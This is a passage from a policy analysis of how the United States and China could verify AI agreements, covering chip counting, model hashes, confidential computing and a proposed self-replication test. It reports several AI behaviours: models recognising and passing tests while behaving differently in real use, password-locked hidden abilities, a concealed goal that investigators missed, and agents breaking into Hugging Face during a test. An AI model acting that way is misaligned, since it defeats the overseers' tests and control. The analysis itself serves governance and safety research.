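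A report of that kind would be the best evidence. Another test is whether Beijing keeps the channel open during a quarrel, which is doubtful because it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. If China sends people from the CAC and Shanghai AI Laboratory who can discuss how a model behaved in a test, it probably wants to learn something about safety. A delegation made up only of trade officials would fit the sceptics' view better. Beijing could also show concern about safety at home by adding tests for catastrophic capabilities to the CAC's filing process or delaying an open-weight release because of a bad result, since either step would cost Chinese companies money without loosening export controls.

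Chinese officials could reasonably apply the same tests to Washington. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Two months later, Bessent praised the agreement with Xi and, in the same interview, called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

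## What could each side verify about the other's AI?

The agreements between Beijing and Washington give neither government a way to check what the other's laboratories are doing. Employees of the leading AI companies want that to change, and wrote in a July 2026 letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

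A government might want to check four things about a foreign model: how much computing power went into it, whether it is the model the company says it is, how it performed in tests, and whether it is safe. Researchers have promising methods for checking the first three, but no reliable method for checking safety, even when a laboratory hides nothing.

| Question | Main method | Maturity in late 2026 | How to cheat |
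|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power? | Satellite images, chip records, power meters | Outsiders can find large sites but can't see what the chips are doing | Hide a site, or disguise the work |
| Which model? | Digital fingerprints, repeating a sample of the work | Pilots on small sets of chips | Run a second, undeclared model |
| What test results? | Joint tests that keep both sides' data secret | Demonstrated between friendly organisations | Train the model to pass, or hide an ability |
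| Is it safe? | No accepted method | Partial evidence only | May need no cheating |

### Counting chips and operations

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which leaves physical traces. Foreign governments can look for large buildings, new power lines and big chip purchases without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips as detectable. But this figure comes from a single analysis, and researchers have done little work on sites whose owners actively hide them.

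A site of that size could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, in about a month. This assumes 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, or about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A somewhat smaller hidden site would need only a little longer.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs are what the owner claims, that they meet the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A party that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check was easiest to evade, so success at the other three would give little assurance.

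Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The last three need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to a foreign body could face prosecution for leaking state secrets. The chip features, taps and sensors will probably be possible to circumvent until engineers do much more work on them.

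Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much work a data centre did, then subtract what its owner declared to find any undeclared work. But if their estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were off by 5%, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could reach the EU threshold in about two months.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are still in research and development. These include meters built into chips, proof that a training run happened as described, and remote off-switches. Verifying a complete stop would be easier than verifying a limit, because an idle data centre uses little power. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause agreed today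 would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow them to reopen.

Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI nevertheless made limits on training scale central to a proposed agreement led by the United States and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, states that a treaty would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly. It uses computing power as a proxy because the science of AI safety is too underdeveloped for direct restrictions. The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model.

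### Identifying a model and confirming its scores

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A laboratory can therefore publish a model's hash without revealing the model, and later prove that a particular file is the model it hashed.

It is harder to prove that a company's customers, or its own researchers, are using the declared model. Inspectors could record a sample of the data entering and leaving the chips, then run the declared model on a trusted computer to see whether it gives the same outputs. They would have to allow for small differences, because the same model's outputs can vary slightly between types of hardware.

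Pilots of such systems have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own project, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing its methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. Amodo has a commercial reason to be optimistic because it builds this equipment. Its pilot is also tiny compared with a modern data centre.

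A test result is useful only if the tester can trust the model, the test and the computer that ran them. Companies usually let outside testers send questions to a model but not examine its weights or training data. Confidential computing could allow more extensive testing. It uses a chip that encrypts the data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and that produces a signed record of the program it ran. Each side can inspect the program beforehand and then see only the result.

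Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a version of this with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected each other's code and ran it on private data that neither side had to reveal. But the three are on good terms. Harack warns that confidential computing was not built to withstand an attack by a great power, and thinks it would be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China would fail if either seriously tried to break it.

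A stronger version would use a neutral data centre that both governments had helped to build and secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They judged the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons much worse, "very limited" at the time and still "limited" after five years. A drone's owner could replace its software the day after inspectors approved it. The Shenzhen promise about keeping humans involved in military decisions is therefore among the hardest to check.

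### Why safety is harder to check than a test score

States could solve most of the problems above by revealing more. If a Chinese company opened its data centres and records to American inspectors, the inspectors could count the chips, compare the hashes and repeat the tests. They still couldn't establish that the model was safe, because the company itself doesn't know whether it is.

A test score describes how a model behaved in the cases tested, but a safety claim also covers untested cases. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load it has never carried because they understand why it stands up. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to work out its behavior in untested cases this way.

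Harack and colleagues describe an especially difficult case, in which a developer could train a dangerous ability into a model and lock it behind a password, so that the model looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the password. They were unsure whether even skilled inspectors with full access would find the ability. More generally, they treat the results of any test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users often find new ones months after release.

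Even an honest developer may be mistaken if the model hides an ability without being directed to. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A foreign inspector with ordinary customer access would have much the same access as the team in Anthropic's experiment that could only question the model and failed to find its concealed goal.

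Confirming a model's test score doesn't show that the test measured the right thing. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors proved a model scored below an agreed limit, someone would still need to work out whether the limit prevents the harm. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, sets a more modest, sensible goal. It defines verification as independently confirming matters such as how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developers tested it properly. A government can confirm that a safety test took place without confirming that the model is safe.

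### A rule against releasing models that copy themselves

The two governments could agree to ban the release of any model above a set level of autonomous replication, the ability to set up working copies of itself without human help. Chinese and Western scientists already made unapproved copying one of their red lines in 2024, and laboratories in both countries test for it.

The negotiators would first have to define the level. Britain's AI Security Institute has divided replication into obtaining computing resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. A workable limit might be that a model, given an internet connection, $1,000 and 48 hours, fails if more than one in 1,000 of its attempts gets a copy running on a computer the testers haven't prepared. The negotiators would also have to decide whether testers may retrain the model to stop it refusing.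 Testers should be allowed to, at least for open-weight models, since any user could do the same.

The limit would affect open models more heavily because they can copy themselves more easily than closed models with the same skills. An open model can download its weights from a public website, whereas a closed model has to steal its own first. Chinese negotiators might still call the limit unfair.

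"Release" needs a definition too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only when a product went on sale might not have stopped them. Extending the rule to cover use inside a laboratory would close this gap but require far more intrusive inspection.

Next, the company would register the model's hash before the test. With an open model, anyone could later download the weights and check them against the hash. With a closed model, inspectors would have to periodically recompute a random sample of its answers. A company that changed its model every few weeks would need repeated tests, or a rule about which changes were too small to require a new one. The hash would also not cover anything an agent had stored in its notes and other files since it was installed.

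Both sides would then run the test, perhaps 3,000 times. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing no copies in 3,000 independent attempts (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If the model never succeeded, the testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that it would succeed less than about once in 1,000 attempts under the same conditions.

A model that copied itself once in every 1,000 attempts would still make about 1,000 copies in a million attempts. The test attempts also have to be independent and resemble real use, so testers would learn little about other tasks by repeating a single task 3,000 times.

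The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose it copies itself in 1% of real opportunities, ten times the limit, but recognises 95% of the tests and never copies itself in those. Only about 150 of the 3,000 attempts would then measure its normal behaviour, and the model would have about a 22% chance of making no copies and passing. If it recognised every test, it would always pass, however many attempts were run.

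Disguising the tests and examining the model's internals would reduce this problem but not remove it. Harack and colleagues suggest training smaller models with the same algorithm to predict how capable the large one should be. A score far below the prediction would be a reason to investigate. They also suggest capping models at a size below the smallest that experts think could pose a serious threat. A cap would avoid much of the uncertainty about testing, but it would forbid many harmless models.

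The company would want to keep its weights secret, and the testers would want to keep their questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to pass. The testers could also use the test to spy. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a tester uses secret questions to learn whether a model recognises a particular kind of military camouflage. The company would therefore need some way to check the test without seeing the questions, such as asking experts from a neutral country to review them.

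The report could contain only the model's hash, the date, the test version, and "pass" or "fail". But even a "fail" would tell a rival that the company had built a model with an unusual ability, so a government might prefer to withdraw the model quietly before the test. The agreement would also have to say what happens if a country refuses a test. According to Baker and colleagues, nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. Two equally powerful countries might find that presumption hard to accept, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what response would be strong enough to deter violations.

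### The dispute over chips

The most direct way to count computing power is to have the chips themselves report it, but this is also the method most likely to remind Beijing of American export controls. TC260 describes those controls in item 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0 of its Framework as maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain (恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链). Item 2.1.4(a) warns that backdoors in chips could let others alter a model, steal its weights, hijack its training or interrupt its work.

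That fear had already arisen over Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 American senators introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the export rules. The CAC cited the calls in Congress for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the CAC published no technical evidence of one.

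The suspicion is still reasonable on engineering grounds. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the whole structure of a modern chip without destroying it, and that proving a new monitoring feature has no hidden purpose may be extremely difficult. American officials would have the same problem with a monitoring feature in a Huawei chip.

Some checks on a chip's location reveal little else about it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates one such method as highly effective and not invasive. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

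The paper recommends using export enforcement as a trial for the tools a future AI agreement would need. This makes technical sense because the tools are much the same and the United States has a reason to pay for them now, but it is a poor way to begin politically. A system for verifying China's compliance with an AI treaty could also reveal which chips had reached China illegally, so Chinese laboratories would have good reason to avoid it. The two governments would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China or a promise not to use treaty data for export cases, though Beijing might not believe such a promise.

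Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American negotiators left export controls out of their September proposal on AI incidents. They couldn't as easily leave export controls out of an agreement that counted chips.

Equipment outside the chip is a better option. A network tap can be a fairly simple device, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory, or each could take samples apart. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might design, build and install such equipment within months with a concentrated effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records data entering and leaving a group of AI chips for later checking. The design is still schematic, but it is meant to work without either side having to trust a processor made by the other. It would answer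 much of the Chinese objection, since an inspector could learn what the chips had been doing without asking Nvidia to add anything to them.

### Open weights, output tests and Chinese sovereignty

Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because outsiders can inspect them, and they have a good recent example. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.AI, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful.

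Open weights make it much easier to identify and test a model, but they give only a rough idea of how much computing power went into training it and don't show whether it is safe. They also reveal nothing about a more capable model that the laboratory is using privately.

Inspection after publication also comes too late to enforce a rule about release. Chinese companies could solve this by giving inspectors the weights a month before release. They would lose little secrecy, since they were about to publish the weights anyway, but an American company that did the same would be handing over its most valuable property. Chinese negotiators could fairly argue that their side was offering far more access than it would receive.

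Chinese companies already submit test results to the CAC and accept numerical pass marks, so a replication test would add a new subject to an existing kind of obligation. Testing only outputs might suit both governments, because it would fit China's current practice and protect American weights. But it would leave out the examination of a model's internals that might reveal a hidden ability, so the easiest test to agree on would also be the easiest for a deceptive model to pass. TC260 has admitted that such models threaten the validity of tests, which would give Chinese negotiators an official text to cite if they wanted to ask for more than output testing.

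China also accepts third-party assessment but has not proposed independent monitors inside companies. This matters for any rule that covers unreleased models, because a company that commissions an assessment chooses what to submit, while a monitor on site might notice a model that nobody had declared. Each side would also doubt the independence of the other's assessors, since Chinese law could require a Chinese assessor to keep quiet and an American contractor could have ties to the Pentagon.

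Beijing would probably object to foreign monitors on grounds of sovereignty, a principle in its Global AI Governance Initiative. But China has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. Both arrangements involve an international body and apply to many countries, and Beijing would probably accept a similar arrangement for AI more easily than a team from Washington. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of the IAEA's methods could guide checks on AI.

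### American secrecy and reluctance to accept limits

Verification would also be difficult on the American side, where leading companies treat their weights as trade secrets and the government wants to keep them from China in particular. Even allies get limited access. tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. If France and Japan can't test a model before release, Washington is very unlikely to offer it to the CAC.

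Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees doesn't solve this, since Anthropic would choose the evaluators. Confidential computing could help by letting a Chinese test run on an American model without Chinese staff seeing the weights. But American companies would have to trust it to withstand Chinese intelligence, and that is the situation in which Harack trusts it least.

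American officials are also reluctant to accept limits. The *Fingerprinting* paper quotes Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, and asked whether China would keep going if the United States stopped. His question is partly about verification, and good evidence of a Chinese pause would answer it, but that evidence wouldn't satisfy officials who want the United States to stay ahead whatever China does.

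American law is moving towards more outside checks on domestic AI developers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. A draft federal bill from June would go further by requiring leading developers to hire licensed independent organisations for regular audits, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. None of this gives China a right to inspect anything, but an American auditor and a Chinese assessor could each sign a statement about a model's hash and test results, which the two governments could compare.

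Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours this sort of modest progress. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and tells the other what it is doing. The talks would not rely on trust. If a Chinese official said that a laboratory tested for self-replication, the Americans could ask how it disguised the tests and what it did when a model recognised them. The answers would show whether anyone had thought seriously about the problem, but not whether the laboratory had run the tests.

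Sheehan also says that Washington should refuse to trade export controls for Chinese safety measures, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't produce real safety work. That argument is persuasive for research, which depends on people wanting to find problems. It is less persuasive for verification, because a tap on a network cable works the same way even if the cable's owner accepted it only in exchange for chips.

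### Do different framings prevent verification?

There is a strong case that differences in how the two governments frame AI risk affect what they could verify, because an agreement has to name what it limits and they fear different things. Beijing sees a proposal to count chips as enforcement of the export controls that TC260 calls a risk, while Washington sees a proposal to open closed models as an attempt to obtain American technology. Each government can therefore describe its refusal of such a proposal as a safety measure.

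The same mistrust would extend to the testers. Before any talks on verification had begun, Wang Lihong of the CAC was accusing foreign countries of inventing test reports to smear Chinese models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects concerns about intent, access and relative advantage to make any talks on AI safety fragile. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that sovereignty, law and commerce may block verification before technical limits do. No instrument measures safety directly, so the two sides would have to rely on judgement in the cases where their ideas of danger differ most.

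The opposing case starts from the Cold War. After the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The two governments had to agree on what counted as a missile, but they didn't have to resolve their disagreement over communism. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to test the measuring equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also notes that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

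On this view, AI verification can also be broken down into checks of narrow facts. A chip count, a hash or the number of copies a model made in 3,000 attempts means the same thing in both countries. Beijing and Washington define loss of control differently, but they don't need a common definition to check whether a copy of a model is running on a particular computer.

Researchers from both countries have worked together on these questions. Bucknall and colleagues found that verification methods and shared testing protocols are among the safer subjects for joint research, because they are less likely than some other safety work to reveal secrets or make models more capable. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on turning broad goals into claims that can be checked. They cautioned that the methods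 vary in maturity and that governments and companies would still have to agree to them.

The Cold War comparison is good evidence that rivals with opposed ideologies can verify narrow facts. It is weaker evidence that AI would be as easy to check, because missiles are large and slow to build, whereas an engineer can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives. Moscow and Washington also had roughly equal arsenals by 1987, while the American government still wants to widen its lead in AI.

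Differences in framing probably matter most when each government decides which facts the other may check. Beijing would probably prefer tests on published weights to chips that report their location, and Washington would rather count chips than give Chinese testers access to its best models. A replication test on an older model from each country would avoid both objections. It would reveal little about the newest systems but would show whether the two sides could agree on a hash, a test and a result.
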